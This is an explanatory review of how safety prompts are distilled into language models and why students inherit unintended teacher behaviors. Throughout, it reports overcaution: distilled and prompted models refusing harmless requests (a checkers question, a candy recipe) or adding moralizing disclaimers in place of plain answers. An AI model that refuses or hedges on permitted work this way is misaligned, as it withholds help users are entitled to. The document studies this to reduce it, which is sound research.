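# Unintended teacher behaviors inherited by models distilled from safety-prompted outputs

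## How a safety prompt is trained into a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the text already in its context. Developers can therefore change its answers by placing a safety prompt, which contains instructions for handling harmful or sensitive requests, before the user's request. The change lasts only while the prompt is there. Context distillation makes it last by training a model to behave without the prompt as it, or another model, behaves with it. The model that answers with the safety prompt in its context is the teacher, and the model that learns to imitate those answers without the prompt is the student. The two often start out as identical copies.

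Under a hypothetical company policy, an assistant must not explain how to make poisonous gases and should give safety warnings where they matter. A developer puts this policy before the question "What happens if I mix bleach with ammonia?" and samples an answer from the teacher model, such as "I can't help with producing dangerous substances. Mixing bleach with ammonia releases toxic fumes, so never combine them. For your safety, please consult a professional." The developer then deletes the policy and keeps the question and answer as a training pair. After training on many such pairs, the student model answers similar questions much as the teacher did, without the policy in its context.

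Developers have several reasons to train a safety prompt into a model instead of including it with every request. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* that a long prompt adds computation and delay to each request. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) add in *PolicyAlign* that models given a long, complex policy only in the prompt follow it unreliably and remain vulnerable to jailbreaks (requests built to get around the rules). They also stress that distillation lets developers adopt a new policy quickly, because it needs little more than the policy itself. A regulator or company can publish a policy long before anyone has collected good example answers for it.

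### Where the method came from

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, while looking for simple ways to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Their prompt was about 4,600 words long and used a lot of context in every conversation, so they wanted a model that would act as if the prompt were there. Training the model on the prompt's text would instead have taught it to write more text like the prompt. Distillation came close to the aim, with the prompted model winning only about 53% of comparisons with the distilled one. Meta later distilled short safety prompts into its Llama 2 models.

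Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) generalized the idea in *Learning by Distilling Context* and treated the 2021 version as a special case. The developer supplies a set of requests and a teacher template, which wraps each request in instructions. A student template determines what the student receives in place of the teacher's full prompt. An output selector, which they also call an "answer extractor", picks out the part of the teacher's output that the student must learn to produce.

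In the bleach example, the student template passes on only the question and the output selector keeps the whole answer, but a developer can change either. If the developer left a line such as "You are a helpful assistant" in the student's context, the student would be trained on the policy only when that line was present. The selector matters most when the teacher reasons before it answers. Snell and colleagues had a teacher add eight-digit numbers step by step, then removed the steps and trained the student on the sums alone. The student's accuracy at adding directly rose from 0% to about 95%. Many current models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, so a developer who distills a safety prompt has to choose whether to train the student on the trace too. According to *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), Deliberative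 Alignment, by Guan and colleagues in 2024, was the first work to use context distillation to produce detailed reasoning about safety rules.

Controlling what the student sees does not determine which part of it the student learns to rely on. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues gave each of four classification tasks an index number. The teacher saw the full instruction for a task, while the student saw only the number and the text to classify. They then reshuffled the numbers and distilled again. If each number had appeared only with texts from its own task, the student still scored 61% on a task when given the wrong number, because it had learned to recognize the kind of text and largely ignored the number. Mixing the texts across tasks reduced this score to 16%. These tasks were harmless, but a safety student might similarly learn to refuse requests that mention chemicals when the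 policy called for refusing requests for instructions for making a gas.

### Two ways to imitate a teacher

The simplest training method is fine-tuning on sampled answers. Write $c$ for the safety prompt, $x$ for the request and $y$ for an answer that the teacher $p_T$ produced with $c$ in its context. The student $p_S$ then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

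The formula penalizes the student for assigning a low probability to each token of the teacher's answer after reading the request and the answer so far. The safety prompt is not in the formula and affects training only through the teacher's answers. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, draw attention to the plain sum over tokens, which gives no extra weight to the few early words where a model commits to helping or refusing.

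A sampled answer shows only the tokens that happened to come up. The other method uses the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, and compares them with the student's by means of the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and average the results with $P$ as the weights. The divergence is zero when the distributions agree. It is not symmetric, so it matters which of the two supplies the weights. In forward KL the teacher does. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) sets out the usual loss, an average over the answer:

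$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

At each position, the teacher predicts the next token from the safety prompt, the request and the answer so far. The student predicts it from the same text without the safety prompt, and its loss measures the gap between the two predictions. Askell and colleagues trained this way. Because a vocabulary can hold 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, they stored only the 50 most probable at each position, and Snell and colleagues approximated the distribution with 100 sampled tokens. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that sampled answers give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and lead to the same objective as full probabilities, which mainly make the signal less noisy.

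Reverse KL swaps the teacher and student in the formula, so the average is weighted by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher begins its answer about bleach with "I" (as in "I can't help") 49.5% of the time, with "Mixing" (a plain warning) 49.5% of the time, and with "Sure" (the start of a recipe) 1% of the time. A narrow student puts 98% on "Mixing" and 1% on each of the others, while an undecided student gives each a third. Forward KL is lower for the undecided student (0.36 nats, against 1.59 for the narrow one) because that student covers all the teacher's openings, even though it starts with "Sure" a third of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow student, at 0.63 nats against 0.91.

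This is why Wu and colleagues chose reverse KL for safety. They care less about reproducing every acceptable answer than about keeping probability away from answers that break the policy. But a student that put its 98% on "I" would also score 0.63, so reverse KL scores the useful warning and the needless refusal the same as long as the teacher produces both equally often.

### On-policy self-distillation

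A student that trains only on the teacher's answers never practices continuing its own. In use, it may start an answer with a word the teacher would not have chosen. It must then continue a text unlike any it trained on, which leads to further errors. Thinking Machines compares this kind of training to watching a grandmaster play chess, where the moves are excellent but come from positions a novice seldom reaches. The remedy is to have the student write the answers and the teacher grade every token.

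Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, gave the name on-policy self-distillation to the version in which one model fills both roles. They worked on mathematics, and the teacher's only advantage was a worked solution in its context. Much of the 2026 work on safety replaces that solution with a safety prompt. In the bleach example the student gets the bare question and writes an answer, perhaps one that opens with "Sure". A copy of the model with the policy in its context then reads the student's answer. The copy writes nothing. In a single pass it computes, at each position, how probable it would have found every possible next token, and training shifts the student's probabilities toward those of the copy. With reverse KL the loss is

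$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim p_S}\,\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The student answers a sampled request without the safety prompt, and the gaps between the student and the prompted teacher are added up over that answer.

Using reverse KL and training on student-written answers are separate choices, though many descriptions present them together. Fu and colleagues train on answers the student wrote but weight their loss by the teacher's probabilities, which is forward KL, and in practice use an even mixture of the two directions. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) derives its method from reverse KL but reports that forward KL worked best. Developers must also decide whether the teacher should change during training. Ye and colleagues found that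 a frozen teacher was much more stable. On medical questions, the student reached 56.8% accuracy with a frozen teacher and 50.0% with one that changed along with the student.

How well this training works depends on what counts as success, because a safer model may also become less useful. Over-refusal, or false refusal, means refusing a harmless request. Researchers measure it by counting how often a model refuses requests that only look dangerous, such as those in the XSTest benchmark. The safety tax is the loss of reasoning ability or usefulness that safety training causes. Both appear in the results of Wu and colleagues, whose experiment closely resembles the bleach example in that the teacher reads a written policy and the student reads only the request. Here are their figures for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

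| Version of the model | Failures on four safety benchmarks, average (%) | XSTest, harmless requests answered (%) | MATH benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.5 | 94.4 | 53.4 |
| Original with the policy in its prompt | 19.3 | 85.2 | 54.2 |
| Fine-tuned on safe sample answers | 8.0 | 81.6 | 40.4 |
| PolicyAlign (on-policy self-distillation) | 7.0 | 88.8 | 54.2 |

Fine-tuning lowered the model's mathematics score by 13 points, while self-distillation did not lower it. The comparison somewhat favors self-distillation, because the sample answers used for fine-tuning came from a different, stronger model, and imitating that model may have caused some of the loss. More surprisingly, the distilled student refused fewer harmless requests on XSTest than the original model did with the policy in its prompt. The difference was large for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, where the student answered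 90.0% of these requests and the prompted model answered 68.8%. A student therefore does not have to end up as cautious as its teacher. A likely reason is that PolicyAlign trains only on requests that violate the policy, so the student never trains on the teacher's answers to harmless ones.

Results also vary with how much of the network the training can change. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the weights fixed and trains small added matrices, which takes fewer computing resources. In mathematics, Thinking Machines found that LoRA was 13% behind full fine-tuning after training on a teacher's answers, and 6% behind after on-policy distillation. In their safety research, Fu and colleagues used full fine-tuning throughout and got stronger results from an earlier method than its inventors had with LoRA.

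### What a prompted answer contains

The teacher's answer about bleach follows the policy by warning about the fumes and leaving out any method for producing them. The wording of the warning, "releases toxic fumes, so never combine them", could have been different and still followed the policy. The answer also does two things the policy's author did not ask for. It opens by refusing something the user never requested, and it advises the user to consult a professional. The policy may also have led the teacher to leave out other content, such as a tip to open a window. Such an omission is easy to miss because nothing in the training pair indicates it.

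In real cases, intended and unintended changes are harder to separate. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, distilled a safety constitution, a list of principles with instructions for risky and less risky requests, into a model that reads images as well as text. When asked about the training of circus elephants, the original model called the usual methods abusive and then described them. The distilled model refused with a stock phrase, briefly explained that such training is cruel, and offered resources on elephant welfare. Wen and colleagues judge this over-cautious. Surely nobody wanted the stock phrase or the loss of detail. The refusal itself is debatable, because the constitution lists injury and pain to animals among the harms a request must not facilitate, and a strict reader could call refusing the intended decision.

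In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the training signal concerns safety. They compared a student's preferred next token with its safety-prompted teacher's and found that about 8% of positions accounted for 80% of the total KL divergence. Within that 8%, they classed 71% of the positions, carrying just over half of the divergence, as neutral with respect to safety. These positions involved punctuation, function words, a different choice of ordinary vocabulary, or the same word with a different degree of confidence. Their safety-critical class includes both turns from complying to refusing and words like "illegal" and "dangerous", so it doesn't separate the decision from its wording.

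## Why a student that matches its teacher copies more than the policy

Punctuation and ordinary vocabulary can take up much of the training signal because distillation compares the student with everything the safety prompt did to the teacher's answers. For one fixed prompt $c$, and with $y$ now standing for a whole answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_S) = \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_S(y \mid x)\big).$$

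*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) defines context distillation by this formula. The loss is zero, its minimum, only when the two distributions match, so the best possible student gives every answer exactly as often as the prompted teacher does, with the same rate of refusals and the same disclaimers, lengths and stock phrases. Training token by token has the same optimum because the chain rule of probability splits the divergence between whole answers into a sum of divergences between next-token predictions, as *Prompt Baking* (2024) shows. Reverse KL also has the same minimum, so the choice of direction matters only when the student fails to match the teacher.

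The formula has no term that separates the changes the policy's author wanted from the side effects, so training the student more thoroughly on the same requests only makes it copy the side effects more faithfully.

### What copying only the policy would mean

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, prove a theorem that helps to define the surplus. They write about correct answers in mathematics, science, tool use and coding, but the theorem holds for any yes-or-no criterion, so compliance with a policy can stand in for correctness. Let $P_0$ be the original model's distribution over answers to a request, $S$ the set of answers that comply, and $\alpha$ the share of compliant answers that the trained student gives. Among all distributions with that share, the one closest to the original model is

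$$Q^{\dagger} = \alpha\,P_0(y \mid y \in S) + (1-\alpha)\,P_0(y \mid y \notin S).$$

This student complies more often but leaves the relative frequencies of the compliant answers alone. Any other student $P$ with the same $\alpha$ has moved further from the original model, by exactly the divergence between the two students:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0) - D_{\text{KL}}(Q^{\dagger}\,\|\,P_0) = D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q^{\dagger}).$$

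Suppose that, when asked about bleach and ammonia, the original model sometimes gives a recipe, sometimes a plain warning, and sometimes a warning with a tip to open a window. A student that had learned only the policy would stop giving the recipe and keep the two kinds of warning in their original proportions. The prompted teacher also changes those proportions, and a student that matches it copies that change. On a harmless request, where all the original model's answers comply with the policy, a student that had learned only the policy would answer just as the original model does, so the policy doesn't require any of the changes the prompt makes.

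The definition is only as precise as the boundary of $S$. If the policy calls for warnings, an answer without one falls outside $S$, and adding the warning is no longer a side effect. Few policies are detailed enough to determine whether each phrase is required.

### Frequent changes outweigh rare ones

The size of each term in the loss depends on probabilities, not on how much anyone minds the change. Take some invented numbers. On harmless requests, a safety prompt raises the share of answers that open with a disclaimer from 5% to 30%, and the share of refusals from 1% to 4%. Treating each as a separate yes-or-no choice, and starting the student as an unprompted copy of the teacher, the two terms are

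$$0.30\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.05} + 0.70\ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.95} \approx 0.324 \text{ nats (disclaimers)},$$

$$0.04\ln\tfrac{0.04}{0.01} + 0.96\ln\tfrac{0.96}{0.99} \approx 0.026 \text{ nats (refusals)}.$$

The disclaimer carries some twelve times the loss, though a user with a harmless question may mind the refusal far more.

The intended effect can also be small in total. Suppose the same prompt raises refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 95%, and a tenth of the training requests are harmful.

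| Effect of the prompt | Without prompt (%) | With prompt (%) | KL on those requests (nats) | Contribution to the average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers on harmless requests | 5 | 30 | 0.324 | 0.291 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 1 | 4 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 60 | 95 | 0.333 | 0.033 |

Here disclaimers contribute almost nine times as much as the refusals the developer wrote the prompt to get. A student trained to the end copies all three effects, but their relative contributions matter when training stops early or the student cannot match everything. Robert and Qader (2026) explain why in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of on-policy self-distillation. Under forward KL, the push on each token's score is proportional to the gap between the student's probability and the teacher's. At the start that gap is 25 percentage points for the disclaimer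 and 3 for the needless refusal, so the student tends to learn the disclaimer sooner.

Something similar happens with real models. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) broke down the gap between a student and a teacher that had a worked solution to each mathematics problem in its context. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the solution accounted for 29.6% of the gap, the template for the model's thinking mode for 55.0%, and the block that introduced the solution, with its instructions, for 15.4%. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the solution's share was 17.3%. A developer who uses the same template for teacher and student would remove the template's share, so the percentages don't carry over to safety prompts. But they show that the text a developer means to teach from can supply less than half of the signal, much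 as Liu and colleagues found for safety.

### Several prompts become one average

A developer may distill several prompts into one student, such as different wordings of a policy or different policies for different products. The student cannot see which one the teacher had. Write $p_C$ for the teacher's distribution under prompt $C$ and $\bar p$ for the average of these distributions over the prompts. The loss then splits in two:

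$$\mathbb{E}_C\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_C\,\|\,p_S) = \mathbb{E}_C\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_C\,\|\,\bar p) + D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,p_S).$$

Only the last term contains the student, and it is zero when the student equals the average. Hossain and colleagues prove this for next-token predictions, as does *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which studies reasoning about text and images. Training cannot remove the remaining term, which is the mutual information between the prompt and the next token, a measure of how much knowing the prompt helps predict that token.

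If a prompt for a children's app makes the teacher open with a disclaimer 50% of the time, and a prompt for a medical tool does so 10% of the time, a student trained equally on both opens with one 30% of the time. That rate suits neither product and leaves 0.102 nats of loss. (Reverse KL produces a geometric average instead, which is 25% here.) The gist-token method avoids this averaging by compressing each prompt into a few special tokens and giving them to the student, so it can tell the prompts apart.

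Averaging dilutes a quirk that only one of ten wordings causes, but it leaves whatever all ten have in common at full strength. It can also erase useful information. A proof in *PAST* (2026) uses the example of a student that writes random bits when the task is to write a string in which all the bits match. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's string in advance and predicts that bit at every position, so a teacher writing on its own would always succeed. The student isn't given that bit, so for the student the teacher's predictions average out to 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Training changes nothing because the student already predicts this.

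A single fixed safety prompt is at the other extreme. Because it is the same for every request, its effects don't average out, and the student can in principle learn all of them.

### What the teacher reads, and who wrote it

Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured how far a student moves when the teacher's extra text changes and everything else stays fixed. Their three datasets covered logic puzzles, questions that require combining several facts, and mathematics, but not safety. The teacher, a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-7B, read one of three kinds of text: a demonstration (a worked solution), feedback on an earlier attempt, or a rephrasing of the question. Each kind came from three sources: a larger model, the 7B model with a program that checked its answers, and the 7B model relying instead on agreement among its own samples. Davion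 and Rui trained 27 students, one for each combination of kind, source and dataset, all with LoRA and for the same number of steps.

Davion and Rui measured how far training had moved each model on the three kinds of text, using the reverse KL from the original model. For each dataset and source, they divided the largest movement among the kinds of text by the smallest. They then did the same across sources for each kind of text. They also compared the directions in which training had changed the weights, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

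| Measure | Different kinds of text, same source | Same kind of text, different sources |
|---|---|---|
| Largest KL divided by smallest, per token (median) | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Largest KL divided by smallest, per answer (median) | 2.80 | 1.25 |
| Similarity of weight changes (mean cosine) | 0.255 | 0.571 |

The content of the text therefore mattered more than its source, though the source still had an effect. Weight changes from the two self-written sources were more similar to each other (mean similarity 0.662) than either was to those from the larger model. This is compatible with some trait of the writer surviving distillation, but the larger model also differed in size, prompting and selection method, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

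The size of the content effect is less certain than it appears in the table. Average answer length ranged from 5 to 622 tokens, which accounts for much of the difference between the per-token and per-answer ratios. Each student comes from a single training run, so smaller differences may not recur with another random seed. The comparison also leaves out standing instructions, the category that includes safety prompts, so the 7.2 ratio can't be assumed to hold for them.

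The more useful result for safety is that shifts in the students' outputs tracked improvement poorly. In mathematics, eight of the nine students showed no detectable change in accuracy although their output distributions had shifted, and the ninth lost 7.7 points. Across the whole experiment, the students' scores on a separate instruction-following test fell by up to 8.3 points. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* that the initial KL between teacher and student did not predict which teacher context would work best. A falling loss shows a developer that the student is becoming more like its teacher, but not whether the changes are the ones the policy called for.

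### When the teacher learns from the student

If the teacher is frozen, the student's rate of an unintended behavior is limited by the teacher's. For example, if the teacher opens 30% of its answers with a disclaimer, a student that matches it will open no more than 30% of its own that way. Some methods instead update the teacher from the student during training, so the limit can change.

Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case they call "artifact amplification". They trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, and after each step moved the teacher's weights 5% of the way toward the student's. The mathematics and science questions included an instruction to put the final answer inside "\boxed{}", while the tool-use questions required another format. During the tool-use stage, the model began to repeat "\boxed" endlessly, and its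 average score on ten benchmarks fell to 0.05%, from 55.3% after the science stage.

The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. The student writes the familiar token, and the teacher, now partly a copy of the student, gives that token a high probability. The next update makes the student more likely to write it, and the next refresh carries that change into the teacher. Since every token contributes to the loss, a frequent token is reinforced many times within a single answer. The divergence between teacher and student fell sharply during the collapse, which is consistent with both having settled on the same token. With a frozen teacher, the average after the same stage was 59.0%. Randomly excluding 75% of the tokens from the loss also made the collapse less severe, though the average still fell to 23.5%.

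None of these experiments used a safety prompt, but a disclaimer is also a frequent phrase, and a prompt that encourages it makes it more frequent still. In the invented example, the prompt raises disclaimers from 5% to 30% of answers, which multiplies their odds by about 8. Suppose the student reaches 30%, the developer makes it the new teacher with the same safety prompt, and the prompt multiplies the odds by the same factor again. The new teacher would open 78% of its answers with a disclaimer, and the next one 97%. A real prompt would probably have less effect on a model that had already absorbed it, so these figures only illustrate a possible direction.

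Refreshing the teacher does not always do harm. In mathematics training, Wang and colleagues replaced the teacher with the student every ten steps, freezing it in between, and got slightly better average results than with a teacher that was never replaced (72.9% against 71.9%). They attribute the harm more to constant small updates, which turn momentary errors into training targets, than to refreshing itself.

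### Is self-distillation at fault, or the extra text?

Researchers disagreed through 2026 about why self-distillation sometimes harms models. Robert and Qader, whose review covers only mathematics, conclude that the harm comes from the nature of the teacher's extra information, not from self-distillation itself. They distinguish information the student can reconstruct from its inputs in use from information it cannot. A driving model with only a camera can infer much of what a teacher with a map of the scene knew, but a model given a new mathematics problem cannot recover the worked solution. A teacher that has the solution also writes without hesitation, so the student learns to drop words such as "wait" and "maybe" that accompany its search for an answer. In one study they cite, reasoning models lost up to 17% of their accuracy in relative terms, while the same information helped models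 trained only to follow instructions.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*. In their experiments, self-distillation failed when the extra information was specific to each mathematics problem, because the student learned an average over solutions it could not see. It worked when the information was a shared rule, such as a system prompt or an alignment preference, which is the closest case in this debate to a safety prompt.

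Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to the method. They argue that any information only the teacher has leaves the irreducible term described above. That term does not affect the average direction of training, but each example still pulls the student toward that example's hidden solution, and these pulls need not cancel over many updates. Their students' accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell, while the students increasingly cited a "reference solution" they had never seen. The proof requires hidden information that varies in ways the question does not reveal. A single fixed safety prompt does not vary, so the irreducible term is zero and this part of the argument does not apply. It would apply if a developer mixed several policies. Even with one prompt, a student can learn to mention hidden rules simply because its teacher mentions them.

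Wang and colleagues also criticize the method, but for changing the model too much. After all four stages, self-distillation with a frozen teacher lowered the average score from the original model's 61.6% to 52.6%, while reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final result, raised it to 69.9%. Shenfeld and colleagues, however, found that self-distillation reduces forgetting. Robert and Qader suggest that both can be right if self-distillation causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning but more than reinforcement learning. They add that the inventors of the method Wang and colleagues tested found that it causes less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and they leave this conflict unresolved.

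Other experiments cast doubt on whether the student learns from the content of the extra text at all. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) reports that mathematics students still improve when the teacher reads a solution to a different problem. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) found that such a solution could work better than the correct one. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 35.6% on four mathematics benchmarks before training, 59.5% after training with the correct solutions, and 67.6% after training with solutions to other problems. After training on science questions, the two versions were nearly equal. Shrestha and Tessier trained each version only once, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the gain did not require the correct solution.

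If the same is true of safety prompts, part of what a student picks up may come from the prompt's tone, length or mere presence rather than its rules. Even an irrelevant prompt might then make a student more cautious, though these experiments did not test that.

Robert and Qader's position seems the better supported of the two when the safety prompt is fixed, since the student can learn a constant rule without seeing it. But their test concerns what a student can learn, so a habit of opening with a disclaimer passes it just as a rule against explaining how to make poisonous gas does.

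## Over-refusal and vague answers

Meta encountered over-refusal and vague answers in 2023, when it distilled safety prompts into its Llama 2 chat models. Those models are long out of date, but Meta's account of what went wrong is still the clearest from a developer.

### Safety context distillation in Llama 2

Meta used context distillation on requests designed to draw out harmful answers. Many of the safety prompts were variations on "You are a safe and responsible assistant", with adjectives such as "respectful" or "wise" swapped in. Some leaned further toward refusal. One described the user's question as unsafe before the model had read it, and another included advice to "point out what is problematic with the human's question" when in doubt.

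Annotators had labeled the requests by type of risk, so Meta could also write an answer template for each type. The template for criminal content had four steps: deal with any immediate danger, decline because the request breaks the policy, suggest legal alternatives, and invite the user to revise the request. Answers written with a template scored higher than those written with a generic prompt on Meta's safety reward model, which rates how safe an answer is.

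Meta found that distilling on ordinary, helpful requests could make the model worse and increase false refusals. When a user asked "Why do people think I like fried chicken?", the original model listed possible reasons, but the distilled model warned against making assumptions based on race or ethnicity and recommended asking individuals about their tastes.

Distillation could make a good answer worse, even on adversarial requests. One user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy. The original model answered no and explained that the symbol came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast. The distilled model responded with objections to political stereotypes and to judging people by their appearance, and did not mention Nast. Meta attributed this to the model giving the safety prompt too much weight and falling back on generic concerns.

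Meta's remedy had five steps:

1. Use only adversarial requests, so that the safety prompt never affects the answers to ordinary ones.
2. Generate an answer with the safety prompt and another without it.
3. Score both with the safety reward model.
4. Keep the prompted answer only if it scores higher than the original.
5. Fine-tune the model on the answers that remain, without the safety prompt.

The comparison in step 4 helped most with requests that the model handled very badly, and it limited the damage on others. But it scored answers only on safety, and a useless refusal can score well on that measure. Meta published an example in which the model is playing a woman with strong opinions about pizza, and a user asks her to go out for a slice after work. A version trained on half of Meta's safety data accepted enthusiastically and scored 0.44 for safety and 0.81 for helpfulness. A version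 trained on all of it declined, calling such opinions inappropriate in a professional setting, and scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. These replies did not come from context distillation, but a filter that compared only their safety scores would keep the refusal. Ordinary requests therefore depend on step 1 for protection.

Meta also measured false refusals while varying the amount of safety data in a later training stage from none to about 100,000 examples. Even with all of it, the model falsely refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, or eight cases. On 210 borderline requests, which sound dangerous but are harmless, the rate rose from 15% to 27% as the safety data increased. One version of the model refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of candy, because it mistook the name for an illegal drug. Meta varied all the safety data together, so these figures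 do not show how much context distillation contributed.

Later methods still reserve the safety prompt for harmful requests. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher can receive an instruction that a request is harmful and that it must refuse, but only when the request is in fact harmful. On harmless requests, the teacher and student receive the same text. Because the teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model, training on its scores for these requests keeps the student close to its original behavior. The harmless requests come from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, so this training may be less effective at preserving the student's original behavior on borderline requests.

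### What a safety prompt does to the teacher

Much of the over-refusal is present before any student is trained. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* reports an experiment in which three Qwen3 models, without any new training, answered harmful and harmless requests, first with no safety prompt and then with a short one. The prompt's only rule was that the model could not answer questions that violated the law, regulations or its own safety policies. In the table, each average covers five test sets, and OR-Bench-Hard is the most difficult of the harmless ones.

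| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests, average (%) | Harmless requests refused, average (%) | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no prompt | 65.7 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, short prompt | 77.9 | 12.5 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, no prompt | 68.9 | 5.1 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, short prompt | 84.2 | 12.7 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, no prompt | 73.8 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, short prompt | 88.7 | 14.4 | 46.9 |

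Adding one rule made every model safer and more than doubled its refusals of harmless requests. A developer who distilled these answers without filtering them would train the student on both changes.

The researchers also tried two more detailed prompts. One named 21 prohibited categories, from violence to biosafety. The other contained three specific rules that a search had retrieved for each request. With these prompts, the models became safer still, but they also matched harmless requests to categories that did not apply, and then refused. The retrieved rules may have encouraged this, because a search returns its closest matches even when no rule is relevant. The detailed prompts were also sterner. Both said outright that the model must refuse, and the one with retrieved rules also forbade "workarounds or alternative approaches". The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of detail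 from that of tone.

Students can learn the same mistaken matching. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 training examples whose reasoning cites safety rules, produced by context distillation. The researchers fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on STAR-1 together with 915 harmless examples. When asked "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", one student linked the question in its reasoning trace to a rule on harassment and discrimination, and refused. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the trace causally affects whether a reasoning model refuses. On average, the students refused 15% to 18% of harmless requests, roughly three times as many as the original models without a safety prompt. Leaving out the 915 harmless examples raised the rate to 19% to 22%, but it also raised the safety scores by 4 to 7 points. These results are the closest evidence on over-refusal in students to the safety-prompt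 case.

Adaptive Safe Context Learning, the researchers' proposed remedy, moves the rules from the prompt into a searchable document of 107 rules. The model can look up the relevant rules when it suspects a problem, or answer directly when it does not. Untrained models with access to the document gave safe answers to at least 93% of harmful requests but refused 23% to 28% of harmless ones, more than they did with the short prompt.

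The researchers therefore trained the models in two stages. They first fine-tuned them on about 3,400 requests with answers from a larger model, which had looked up the rules for some harmless requests and not for others. They then used reinforcement learning, in which an answer to a sensitive but harmless request earned 0.5 points for being safe and 1 more for helping. The models tended to look up the rules too often, so when some of the answers sampled for a request used the rules and others didn't, the researchers gave extra weight to the rarer choice. The final models gave safe answers to about 99% of harmful requests and refused only 4% to 6% of harmless ones, about the same rate as the original models without a safety prompt.

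That result probably overstates how well the method works. Qwen3Guard, a content classifier, supplied the training rewards and also scored the final tests. The harmless training requests came from the same collection as OR-Bench-Hard, where reinforcement learning cut the 4-billion-parameter model's refusals from 47% to 6%. On XSTest, it cut them only from 13.6% to 7.6%, still more than twice the original model's 3.2%. The method also requires the developer to keep the rules available whenever the model is in use, which distillation is partly meant to avoid.

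### What a stock refusal sentence teaches

A safety-prompted teacher often opens with a stock refusal and then explains it. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on these two parts separately. They took 256 harmful requests with safe answers from an existing dataset and used a larger model to rewrite every answer as a refusal sentence followed by a rationale explaining what was wrong with the request. They then made versions with only the sentence or only the rationale, and others that moved the sentence or changed how specific the rationale was. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned four base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The answers resemble a safety-prompted teacher's in form but did not come from one.

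The table gives results for two of the models. The harmless requests come from XSTest and the harmful ones from MaliciousInstruct.

| Form of the safe answers in training | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless requests answered (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests answered (%) | Mistral-7B, harmless requests answered (%) | Mistral-7B, harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then rationale | 39 | 2 | 49 | 0 |
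| Refusal sentence only | 48 | 2 | 56 | 1 |
| Rationale, then refusal sentence | 60 | 4 | 60 | 2 |
| Rationale only | 71 | 6 | 75 | 6 |
| Rationale in general terms | 66 | 2 | 69 | 3 |
| Rationale naming the requested action | 80 | 5 | 83 | 8 |

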